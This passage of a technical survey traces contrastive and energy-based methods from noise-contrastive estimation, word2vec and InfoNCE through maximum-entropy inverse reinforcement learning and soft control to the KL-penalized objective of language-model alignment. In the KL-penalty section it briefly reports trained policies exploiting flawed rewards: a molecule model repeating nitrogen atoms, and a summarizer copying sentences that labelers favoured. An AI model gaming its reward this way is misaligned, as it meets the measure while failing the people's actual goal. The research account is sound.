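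Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, uses a similar objective to learn embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Its classifier receives a word x and a second word y, and judges whether y came from the text around x or from a noise distribution. The log-odds are the inner product of an embedding of x and an embedding of y, u_y · v_x, without the correction for the noise probability that NCE requires. This is negative sampling. As Ma and Collins show, it amounts to fitting

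p(y | x) = p_noise(y) exp(u_y · v_x) / Z(x)

on the assumption that Z(x) is the same for every x. The formula has the shape of the tilted distribution, with the noise in the place of the reference model. The inner product therefore measures how much more probable y is near x than under the noise. If the noise follows the overall frequencies of words, it estimates their pointwise mutual information, log(p(y | x) / p(y)), up to a constant, a result that Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had reached in 2014. Mikolov and colleagues wanted useful embeddings, not probabilities, so the missing correction did them no harm.

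### Ranking against binary classification

Mnih and Teh's objective and word2vec's are both binary, since the classifier judges one candidate at a time. In 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues introduced a ranking version, which trains the model to pick the true next word y₀ out of a list that also contains K noise words. Ma and Collins gave the first rigorous analysis of when each version is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the true distribution as the amount of data grows.

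Suppose we see a context x and the K + 1 candidates in random order. The probability that candidate yₖ is the true one is

[p(yₖ | x) / p_noise(yₖ)] / Σⱼ [p(yⱼ | x) / p_noise(yⱼ)]

Now substitute exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x) for p(y | x). Every term, above and below the line, contains the same factor 1/Z(x), which cancels:

exp(r(x, yₖ) − log p_noise(yₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ) − log p_noise(yⱼ))

The ranking objective maximizes the logarithm of this expression for the true word. The method is consistent for any K ≥ 1, however Z(x) varies between contexts, as long as some parameter setting gives the true conditional distribution. An earlier method, which estimates the likelihood gradient by importance sampling, has a bias that disappears only as K goes to infinity.

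In the binary version, each candidate stands alone and nothing cancels. Its log-odds are

r(x, y) − γ − log p_noise(y) − log K

with a single constant γ for all contexts. These can be correct only if p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) − γ), so log Z(x) must equal γ in every context. The model must therefore be flexible enough to normalize itself. This imposes one constraint per context, usually far more constraints than the model has parameters.

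Ma and Collins prove that the difference matters using an example with two equally common contexts and two words. The model has two adjustable strengths, θ₁ for word 1 in context 1 and θ₂ for the other three combinations. Their true values are 1 and 3. In context 1 the words' strengths sum to 4, so their probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. In context 2 the strengths sum to 6, and each word has probability 1/2. With uniform noise, the binary objective fits θ₁ / exp(γ) to 1/4 exactly, but it must fit the single value θ₂ / exp(γ) to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, and the best fit is their average, 7/12. After normalization, word 1 gets probability 0.30 in context 1 instead of 0.25, and more data or more noise samples do not correct the error. The ranking objective recovers the right odds of 1 to 3 because it compares words only within a context.

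The ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) determines rewards only up to a constant for each context, so it provides no estimate of Z(x). With a single noise sample, it is a Bradley-Terry model in which each candidate's score is r(x, y) − log p_noise(y). From 2024 onward, some preference losses in alignment derive from the ranking and binary versions of NCE, with prompts as the contexts and whole responses as the candidates.

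The stronger assumption hurt performance less in experiments than the counterexample suggests. Ma and Collins trained recurrent networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with up to 1,600 noise words per example. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, where lower is better. Some runs added a penalty on the square of log Z(x), which pushes Z(x) toward one in every context.

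| Training objective | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking, K = 1,600 | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary, K = 1,600 | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

Without the penalty, the binary version performed best at every size. Ma and Collins infer that the networks were flexible enough to keep Z(x) nearly constant. The penalty also helped maximum likelihood, which needs no assumption about Z(x), so keeping Z(x) nearly constant probably reduces overfitting when data are scarce. In simulations with a simpler model that could not normalize itself, the binary version did much worse. Its KL divergence from the true distribution rose from 0.19 with 100 contexts to 0.26 with 400, while the ranking version's error did not depend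 on the number of contexts.

### InfoNCE

In 2018 Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals used a ranking objective to learn representations of data such as speech and images, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their loss, InfoNCE, is

−log [exp(f(x, y₀)) / Σⱼ exp(f(x, yⱼ))]

where y₀ belongs with x, for example as a later stretch of the same recording, and the other candidates come from elsewhere in the data. The noise distribution is therefore p(y), the overall distribution of the data, and the score f has no correction for it. The derivation of the ranking version shows that the best score is

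f(x, y) = log(p(y | x) / p(y)) + a term that depends only on x

Training in this case does not require knowing the noise density, but the score gives the probability of y only relative to p(y), as in word2vec.

The average of log(p(y | x) / p(y)) over matching pairs is the mutual information between x and y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With N candidates in total, log N minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. The loss cannot be negative, so the bound cannot exceed log N. With 256 candidates, that limit is about 5.5 nats, however closely x and y are related.

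### Choosing the noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested noise that resembles the data because a classifier can separate very different noise without learning much about the data's structure. In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) showed that the ideal noise generally does not match the data exactly, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. They fixed the total number of data and noise samples and looked for the noise that minimizes the squared error of the fitted parameters when that number is large.

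One of their cases is a normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance. If the noise must also be normal, with as many noise samples as data samples, the best noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. Without that restriction, and with nearly all samples being noise, the best density for a single parameter θ is proportional to

p_data(y) × |∂ log p_model(y) / ∂θ|

The best noise is concentrated where data are common and the model's log-probability is sensitive to the parameter. For the variance θ of a normal distribution with mean zero, this sensitivity at a point y is proportional to |y² − θ|. It is zero one standard deviation from the mean, so the best noise avoids those points.

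Chehab and colleagues conjecture that when there are very few noise samples, all the noise should sit on one or two points. They treat this as an approximation, since such noise would violate the condition that noise cover the data. They also found that the usual half-and-half split is optimal when the noise has the same distribution as the data, but for other noise the best share is generally below half. Their formula is hard to apply directly because it requires the data distribution being estimated. Their experiments fit only a single parameter of a normal distribution in one or two dimensions.

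High-dimensional data pose a more serious problem. In *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) studied a common choice of noise, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data. They constructed data with d independent coordinates, each with a density proportional to exp(−y⁴/σ⁴), which has one peak and looks much like a normal curve. The overlap between data and noise can be measured by the integral of the square root of the product of their densities, which equals 1 when the two distributions are identical. In one dimension the overlap is about 0.99. Overlaps multiply across independent coordinates, so it falls to about 0.38 in 100 dimensions and below 0.0001 in 1,000.

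When the data and noise barely overlap, the classifier can confidently separate nearly all samples, so those samples carry almost no information about the parameters. Lee and colleagues proved that the loss near the correct parameters becomes exponentially flat as the dimension d grows, which stalls ordinary gradient descent. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy also grows exponentially, even with a better optimizer. Their proof covers one family of data distributions, so it does not show that Gaussian noise always fails.

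Small differences also multiply in text. Mnih and Teh could draw noise words according to their overall frequency because their model chose only one next word at a time. A whole response drawn this way is a jumble that a classifier can recognize almost at once, so an energy-based model of complete responses needs noise that already reads like text.

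## 2005 to 2018: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns it. The inverse approach suits tasks such as driving, where people can show good behavior more easily than they can write a formula for it. The maximum-entropy version is an energy-based model whose outputs are trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions.

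### Many rewards for one behavior

Demonstrations do not determine a reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behavior optimal, so it fits any data. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on an earlier proposal by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that partly avoids this problem. The proposal assumes that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. A learner whose routes have the same average features as the expert's then earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

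However, many distributions over routes have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, following Jaynes. Write f(τ) for the list of feature totals of a trajectory τ, and f̄ for the expert's averages. The problem is to maximize −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1. Jaynes's derivation applies, with one Lagrange multiplier for each feature. If θ is the list of these multipliers, the result is

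p(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

The multipliers are the reward weights, with r(τ) = θ · f(τ). Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory e times as probable. The model can accommodate an expert who sometimes produces poor trajectories, because it assigns them some probability.

Maximum likelihood gives the same weights. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

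f̄ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

which is the Boltzmann machine's rule again, an average over the data minus an average over the model. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, but on a small enough map one can compute Z exactly by working backward from the destination. If Z(s) is the sum over all routes from state s to the destination, then

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′)

where the sum runs over the actions a available in s, and s′ is the state that a leads to. At the destination, Z is one.

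The sum Z can diverge when routes may contain loops. If every junction offers three roads, each with a reward of −1, there are about 3ⁿ routes of n roads. Each has weight e⁻ⁿ, so their total weight grows as (3/e)ⁿ. The number of routes grows faster than their weights shrink, which makes Z infinite even though every road has a negative reward.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the roads and turns on a route. After cleaning the data, they fitted the weights on a fifth of the trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route.

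| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest cost | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a clear margin. This approach fails when drivers are inconsistent. The action-based model chooses a turn at each junction with probability proportional to the exponential of the best reward obtainable after that turn. The fourth row uses that model's weights to find the single route with the highest total reward.

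The maximum-entropy model's gains over the action-based model in matched distance are small, though statistically significant. The difference in log-probability means that it gave actual routes almost three times the probability, on a geometric average. Part of this difference may come from a computational shortcut, since Ziebart and colleagues normalized over a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all routes.

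Their example of three equally good routes from A to B shows how the two models differ. One route leaves A by its own road, while the other two share their first road and then split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, because the two roads out of A have equal value. On the return trip from B, the probabilities can be different. This effect, known as label bias, occurs because the action-based model normalizes at each junction, regardless of how many good routes lie beyond.

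The partition function also helped predict where a taxi was going. If a driver has traveled from A to B, the probability of each possible destination is proportional to its prior probability times Z(B)/Z(A), where Z(A) and Z(B) are sums over the routes from A and B to that destination. A cab that has driven west has few good routes left to an eastern destination, so the ratio for that destination is small.

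### Random outcomes and the soft Bellman equation

On a road map, each turn always leads to the same road. When actions have random outcomes, a trajectory depends on both choice and chance. The 2008 paper approximated the trajectory's probability by multiplying exp(r(τ))/Z by the probabilities of the random outcomes. This approximation assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behavior.

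This can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or −3 on the toss of a fair coin, for an average of 0. The trajectory weights are e¹ = 2.72 for the safe action and 0.5 × e³ + 0.5 × e⁻³ = 10.07 for the gamble, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 79% of the time. Almost all of the gamble's weight comes from the lucky outcome, as if the agent could influence the coin.

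Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the error to conditioning on the future. An agent choosing an action knows the past states but not the coming ones. Their causal entropy therefore adds up the entropy of each action given only what the agent has already seen:

H = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Maximizing causal entropy while matching average features leads, through the same multipliers, to maximizing expected reward plus causal entropy. One can solve this backward from the last step. In the final state s, the best distribution over actions is the Boltzmann distribution, and the maximum is the log of its partition function, log Σ exp(r(s, a)). Call this V(s). One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward plus the average of V over the states that may follow. This total, Q(s, a), takes the place of the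 reward, and the rest of the problem is the same. At every step,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where E is the average over random outcomes and the sum runs over actions. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation, and V is the soft value. Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equation for the best possible reward. With n actions, the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most log n, so options that are nearly as good also raise the value.

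When outcomes are certain, taking exponentials gives

exp(V(s)) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) × exp(V(s′))

which is the recursion for Z(s) on the road map. The soft value is therefore the logarithm of a partition function over everything that can still happen. In the example with three routes of reward r, the shared road leads to a junction with a soft value of r + log 2, assuming that all the reward comes after the split. The driver therefore takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and each of its two branches half the time, so every route again has probability 1/3. Normalizing at each junction gives the right distribution over whole routes as long as the value at each junction includes the sum over routes beyond it.

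When outcomes are random, the soft value averages the logarithms of the later partition functions, whereas the 2008 approximation averages the partition functions. With the soft value, the gamble has Q = 0, and the agent chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The agent still gambles sometimes because its choices are modeled as noisy, but the calculation no longer favors lucky outcomes.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, among all ways to predict actions from past information, the causal-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log loss, given the average features and the known dynamics. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with five noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. The maximum-margin controller performed poorly because no reward made those demonstrations optimal. The controller from the causal-entropy reward had a lower true cost than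 the demonstrations.

### Paying to depart from passive dynamics

Researchers in control theory reached similar equations from the forward problem, where the reward is known. Kappen (2005), in *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, considered a system that moves partly by itself, partly under random noise and partly under a controller that pays for its effort. The equation for the lowest expected cost J is nonlinear and normally intractable in many dimensions. Kappen substituted

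J = −λ log ψ

and showed that ψ obeys a linear equation if the cost of control is inversely proportional to the noise. In one dimension, λ is the product of the control cost and the noise variance. ψ is then a sum over the paths of the uncontrolled system, each weighted by exp(−cost/λ), so J is −λ times the logarithm of a partition function. The temperature in this case depends on physical noise, which one could measure. Kappen credits the logarithmic substitution to Erwin Schrödinger and its first use in control to Wendell Fleming.

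In one of his examples, a drifting particle must pass through one of two slits at positions 1 and −1. If h is the time left and ν the noise variance, the best control at position x is

u = (tanh(x / (νh)) − x) / h

Near the middle, tanh(x / (νh)) is about x / (νh), so the control steers the particle toward the middle when νh is greater than one and toward the nearer slit when it is less. The controller should delay choosing a slit while noise may still carry the particle to either side.

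One can estimate ψ by simulating the uncontrolled system and averaging the path weights, but this works badly when good paths are rare. In another slit example, most simulated paths hit the wall, and even with 100,000 paths the estimate of J was off by up to about 6 for some starting positions. With 100 paths steered toward the openings, and weights that corrected for the steering, the largest error was around 0.1.

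Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), found a version for discrete states. The system has passive dynamics p(s′ | s), the probabilities of moving to each next state without control. The controller may replace them with any π(s′ | s), but pays the KL divergence from π to p. In terms of reward, the problem at each state is

V(s) = r(s) + max over π of { Σ π(s′ | s) V(s′) − KL(π ‖ p) }

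The derivation is the one for maximum entropy with p as the base distribution. The best choice and the resulting value are

π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)) / Σ p(s″ | s) exp(V(s″))

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(V(s′))

Writing z(s) = exp(V(s)) turns the second equation into

z(s) = exp(r(s)) × Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

which is linear in z. A computer can solve it by starting with z = 1 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. No search over controls is necessary, because the formula for π already contains the best one.

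Suppose a single move leads to A, B or C, with passive probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each passive probability by the exponential of its reward gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79. Dividing by the sum gives controlled probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The expected reward is 1.35, and the KL divergence from the passive probabilities is 0.32. The difference is 1.03, the logarithm of 2.79. If the passive probability of C were zero, the controller could not reach C, however large the reward there.

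For whole trajectories ending in a terminal state, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, give the result of optimal control as

p*(τ) = p(τ) exp(r(τ)) / z(s₀)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the passive dynamics and z(s₀) the partition function from the starting state. This is the tilted distribution from alignment, with passive dynamics in the place of the reference model. The passive probabilities also prevent the divergence that can occur on the road map. They sum to one, so if no reward is positive, z cannot exceed one.

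Dvijotham and Todorov concluded that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case of uniform passive dynamics. This is exactly true, apart from a fixed cost per step, if every state has the same number of successors. If the numbers differ, choosing uniformly at each state does not make all routes equally likely. On the map with three routes, a random driver takes the separate route half the time, so using that driver as the passive dynamics gives the same probabilities as the action-based model.

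They also found a faster way to learn from demonstrations. Fitting the reward directly requires recomputing z after every update, so they fitted V instead, which needs only sums over the next state. They then calculated the reward from V and the passive dynamics. On grid worlds, this gave the same result as the maximum-entropy method about 20 times faster.

The two lines fit into one equation. If actions can have random outcomes, and the agent pays β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, then

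V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β)

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] as before. When every state offers n actions, a uniform reference policy and β = 1 give the maximum-entropy policy, with a soft value lower by log n for each remaining step.

### Estimating the partition function with a policy

Dynamic programming is practical only for small sets of states with known dynamics, which excludes most robots. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the partition function by importance sampling instead. If trajectories τ₁, …, τ_M come from a known distribution q, then

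Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Earlier methods kept q fixed, for example uniform or close to the demonstrations. The estimate is most accurate when q is proportional to exp(r(τ)), because every term then equals Z. But this is the model's own distribution, which changes with the reward, so guided cost learning trains q as a policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward. Each round runs the policy, updates the reward using all samples so far, and improves the policy using the newest ones. If the policy maximizes reward plus entropy, it approaches the Boltzmann distribution.

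The sampled sum also needs to include the demonstrations when batches are small. Otherwise training can raise the demonstrations' reward without limit, because no term in the estimate of Z rises with it. Finn and colleagues report that this happened often.

The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack. With a hand-written reward, it moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, and the earlier method, which used fixed samples, never did. In the other task, the robot poured almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. The policy from guided cost learning succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, compared with 10% for the earlier method.

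When Finn and colleagues kept the learned reward for pouring and used it to train a new policy for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. The reward explained the demonstrations only near the trajectories used to fit it. For their hardest tasks, they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

### A discriminator that contains the policy

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts that train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the data rather than the generator. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved that guided cost learning is a particular kind of GAN.

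If data come from p(τ) and the generator's outputs from q(τ), in equal numbers, the best discriminator is p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)). An ordinary GAN learns this ratio as a whole, since it usually cannot compute q(τ). A policy's density is often known, however, and then only p needs learning. Using a Boltzmann distribution for p gives

D(τ) = (exp(r(τ)) / Z) / (exp(r(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

The discriminator's log-odds are

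r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

so −log Z is simply an adjustable constant in a logistic classifier. The log-odds are those of noise-contrastive estimation with one noise sample per data sample. The difference is that the noise comes from the policy, which keeps improving.

The proof has three steps. Let μ be the equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and let m(τ) = ½ exp(r(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ) be the model's estimate of its density. Up to terms that do not depend on r or Z, the discriminator's loss is

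log Z − E_data[r(τ)] + 2 E_μ[log m(τ)]

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_μ[exp(r(τ)) / m(τ)], the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function.

The second step differentiates the loss with respect to a reward parameter θ. With the sign reversed, the result is

E_data[∂r/∂θ] − E_μ[(exp(r(τ)) / (Z m(τ))) × ∂r/∂θ]

This is the difference between a data average and a model average. The factor in the second term reweights the mixture to represent the model.

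Finally, the generator's loss, the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own outputs, simplifies to

log Z − (E_q[r(τ)] + H(q))

where H(q) is the entropy of the policy. The policy therefore maximizes reward plus entropy, as in guided cost learning. If Z is the true partition function, this loss is the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the Boltzmann distribution.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. Finn and colleagues say the analysis is largely the same for random dynamics, because the reward parameters do not affect the transition probabilities. But if the target distribution multiplies those probabilities by exp(r(τ)), as in the 2008 approximation, the policy generally cannot match it. In the gamble, the coin lands well 99.8% of the time under the target distribution after the agent gambles, but no policy can change the coin's actual odds.

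Including the density in the discriminator also preserves the reward. When the generator matches the data, the best ordinary discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, uses such a discriminator and keeps only the policy. When the discriminator includes the density, D is also ½ everywhere, but r(τ) − log Z still equals log p(τ).

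Dai, Almahairi and colleagues reached a similar result in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) by adding an entropy bonus to a different adversarial objective. In their analysis, the best discriminator is the energy of the data up to a constant, but the energy of outputs that never occur in the data is undetermined.

The method requires a policy with a computable density, which could also be fit directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Finn and colleagues argued that direct fitting can be worse when the policy is too simple to match the data, because maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL. Fitting a flexible reward first and then training the policy by reverse KL gives better but less diverse outputs. They named autoregressive models as suitable generators and suggested the approach might apply to language.

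### What demonstrations leave undetermined

The 2016 proof came without an experiment. Fu, Luo and Levine implemented the trajectory-level discriminator in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and found that it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the method scored −671, while the expert scored 1,811. Judging whole trajectories made the learning signal too noisy, and the discriminator overfitted.

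Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

When the policy matches the expert, D is ½ and f(s, a) equals log π(a | s). By the soft Bellman equation, this is

Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The discriminator therefore learns the reward mixed with differences in the soft value V. This mixture was good enough for imitation. AIRL scored 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, close to the expert's score and to GAIL's 1,643. But the mixture depends on the environment in which the expert acted, because V does.

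Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described this ambiguity in 1999. For any function Φ of the state, the shaped reward

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policy as r, where γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Without discounting, one can see the reason by adding up the extra terms along a trajectory. Everything cancels except Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is the same at every possible end, all trajectories from a given start gain the same amount, which the partition function absorbs. Demonstrations in one environment therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

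The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the learned reward attaches a bonus to turning left, because left used to lead toward the goal. If a wall now blocks that path, the bonus for turning left remains. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split the score into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They proved that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the soft value, each up to a constant. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.

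In a test of transfer, the team learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forward, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. With the state-only version of AIRL, the robot learned to crawl with its remaining legs and scored 130. A policy copied from the original robot with GAIL scored −59, and training on the true reward gave 316. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower the score when the robot stays the same. On the ordinary Half-Cheetah task, the state-only version scored 892, about half the unrestricted version's score.

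Even under these conditions, the scale of the reward depends on an assumption about noise, as it does with choice data, because the model fixes the temperature at one.

For text, restricting the reward to states does not remove the shaping ambiguity. The state is the text so far, including the last token, so a reward on states can depend on every action. The states are also not all linked, because each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The probabilities of complete responses determine the total reward of each response, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total divides among the tokens.

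## 2017 to 2022: the KL penalty in language-model training

By 2006, control theorists knew how to maximize reward while subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from a system's passive dynamics. A decade later, machine-learning researchers replaced the passive dynamics with a trained sequence model. They then replaced hand-written rewards with rewards learned from people's comparisons of outputs. This produced the standard objective for alignment.

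### From melodies to conversation

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a recurrent network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. The team turned a short list of rules from a composition textbook into a reward, for example for staying in key and repeating motifs. They then trained a copy of the network to maximize

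(average reward) / c − KL(policy ‖ original network)

Multiplying this by c shows that c is the β of alignment work.

Earlier work on translation and dialogue had used pretraining only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning overwrote what the network had learned from data. This does little harm if the reward covers everything that matters, but Jaques and colleagues knew their rules were incomplete, so they wanted the original network to keep supplying what the rules left out. The KL term also contains the policy's entropy, which keeps the melodies varied.

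They compared three learning algorithms, one of which left out the entropy. All three almost eliminated repeated notes and raised the share of notes in motifs from 5.9% to about 70% or more, although one put 28.7% of notes out of key. Listeners rated all three sets of melodies above the original network's. Another network, trained on the rules alone, chose notes to which the original network gave an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, which is no better than picking at random from the 38 possible actions.

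A second test used molecules written as strings of characters. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. But the model could earn reward by repeating a single nitrogen atom or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so the team had to add rules against both. The final molecules were simpler than the original network's and scored lower on a measure of resemblance to drugs. The flaws in the reward had a large effect on the results even with a KL penalty.

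Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied KL control to open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their system learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations and could not try new replies during training. Most deep reinforcement learning works poorly in this setting. Here the KL penalty kept the policy near replies for which the recordings contained some evidence.

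### Rewards learned from comparisons

The learned reward used in language-model training came from work on robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A network gave each time step a reward, and the total over a clip was the clip's score in a Bradley-Terry model. They trained the policy on these rewards while still collecting comparisons. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

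The team set the zero point by shifting the rewards to average zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is much better. When the plain Bradley-Terry model gives the worse clip a 1% chance of winning a comparison, the adjusted model gives it about 6%, so a careless answer distorts the fitted rewards less.

Christiano and colleagues used no reference model, because their policies did not start from a pretrained model worth staying close to. They relied instead on new comparisons of each policy's current behavior, which kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

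In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the learned reward with the KL penalty. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, so the reward model's loss followed Luce's rule for four options. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximize average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the same objective that InstructGPT later used.

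The team gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards entropy, it keeps the policy where the reward model is still accurate, and in their style tasks it was part of what defined the task. Labelers in those tasks judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so coherence and relevance had to come from the reference model. Without the penalty, a model trained on an automatic measure of sentiment wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

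Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to have a variance of one over the reference model's responses, so the choice of β no longer depended on how consistent the labelers were. Runs that differed only in random seed could still end at quite different KL divergences, so for the style tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text.

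After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The summarization results were more doubtful. A model trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labelers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The KL penalty does not protect against this kind of bias, because copied sentences are fluent text to which the reference model also assigns fairly high probability.

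### The optimum of the penalized objective

Ziegler and colleagues also wrote down the best possible policy for this objective. To derive it, fix a prompt and write the objective as

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The tilted distribution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

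If we substitute this into J, the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)) = β × (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*))

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective has only one maximum, β log Z, which it reaches when the policy equals the tilted distribution and the KL divergence is zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the conditions that the reward must have an upper limit and the reference model must give every response some probability. The identity also holds for policies that are not optimal, so if training can only choose from a limited set of policies, the best one has the smallest reverse KL divergence to the tilted distribution, even if that divergence is large. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to an agent's whole trajectories.

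The numbers from the example of Todorov's passive dynamics can be reused here as reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for responses A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, Z is about 2.79, and the tilted distribution of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 achieves the maximum objective, log Z, or 1.03. Staying at the reference model has an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. Always choosing C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. These two policies fall short of the maximum by 0.33 and 0.64, which equal their KL divergences from the tilted distribution.

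| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
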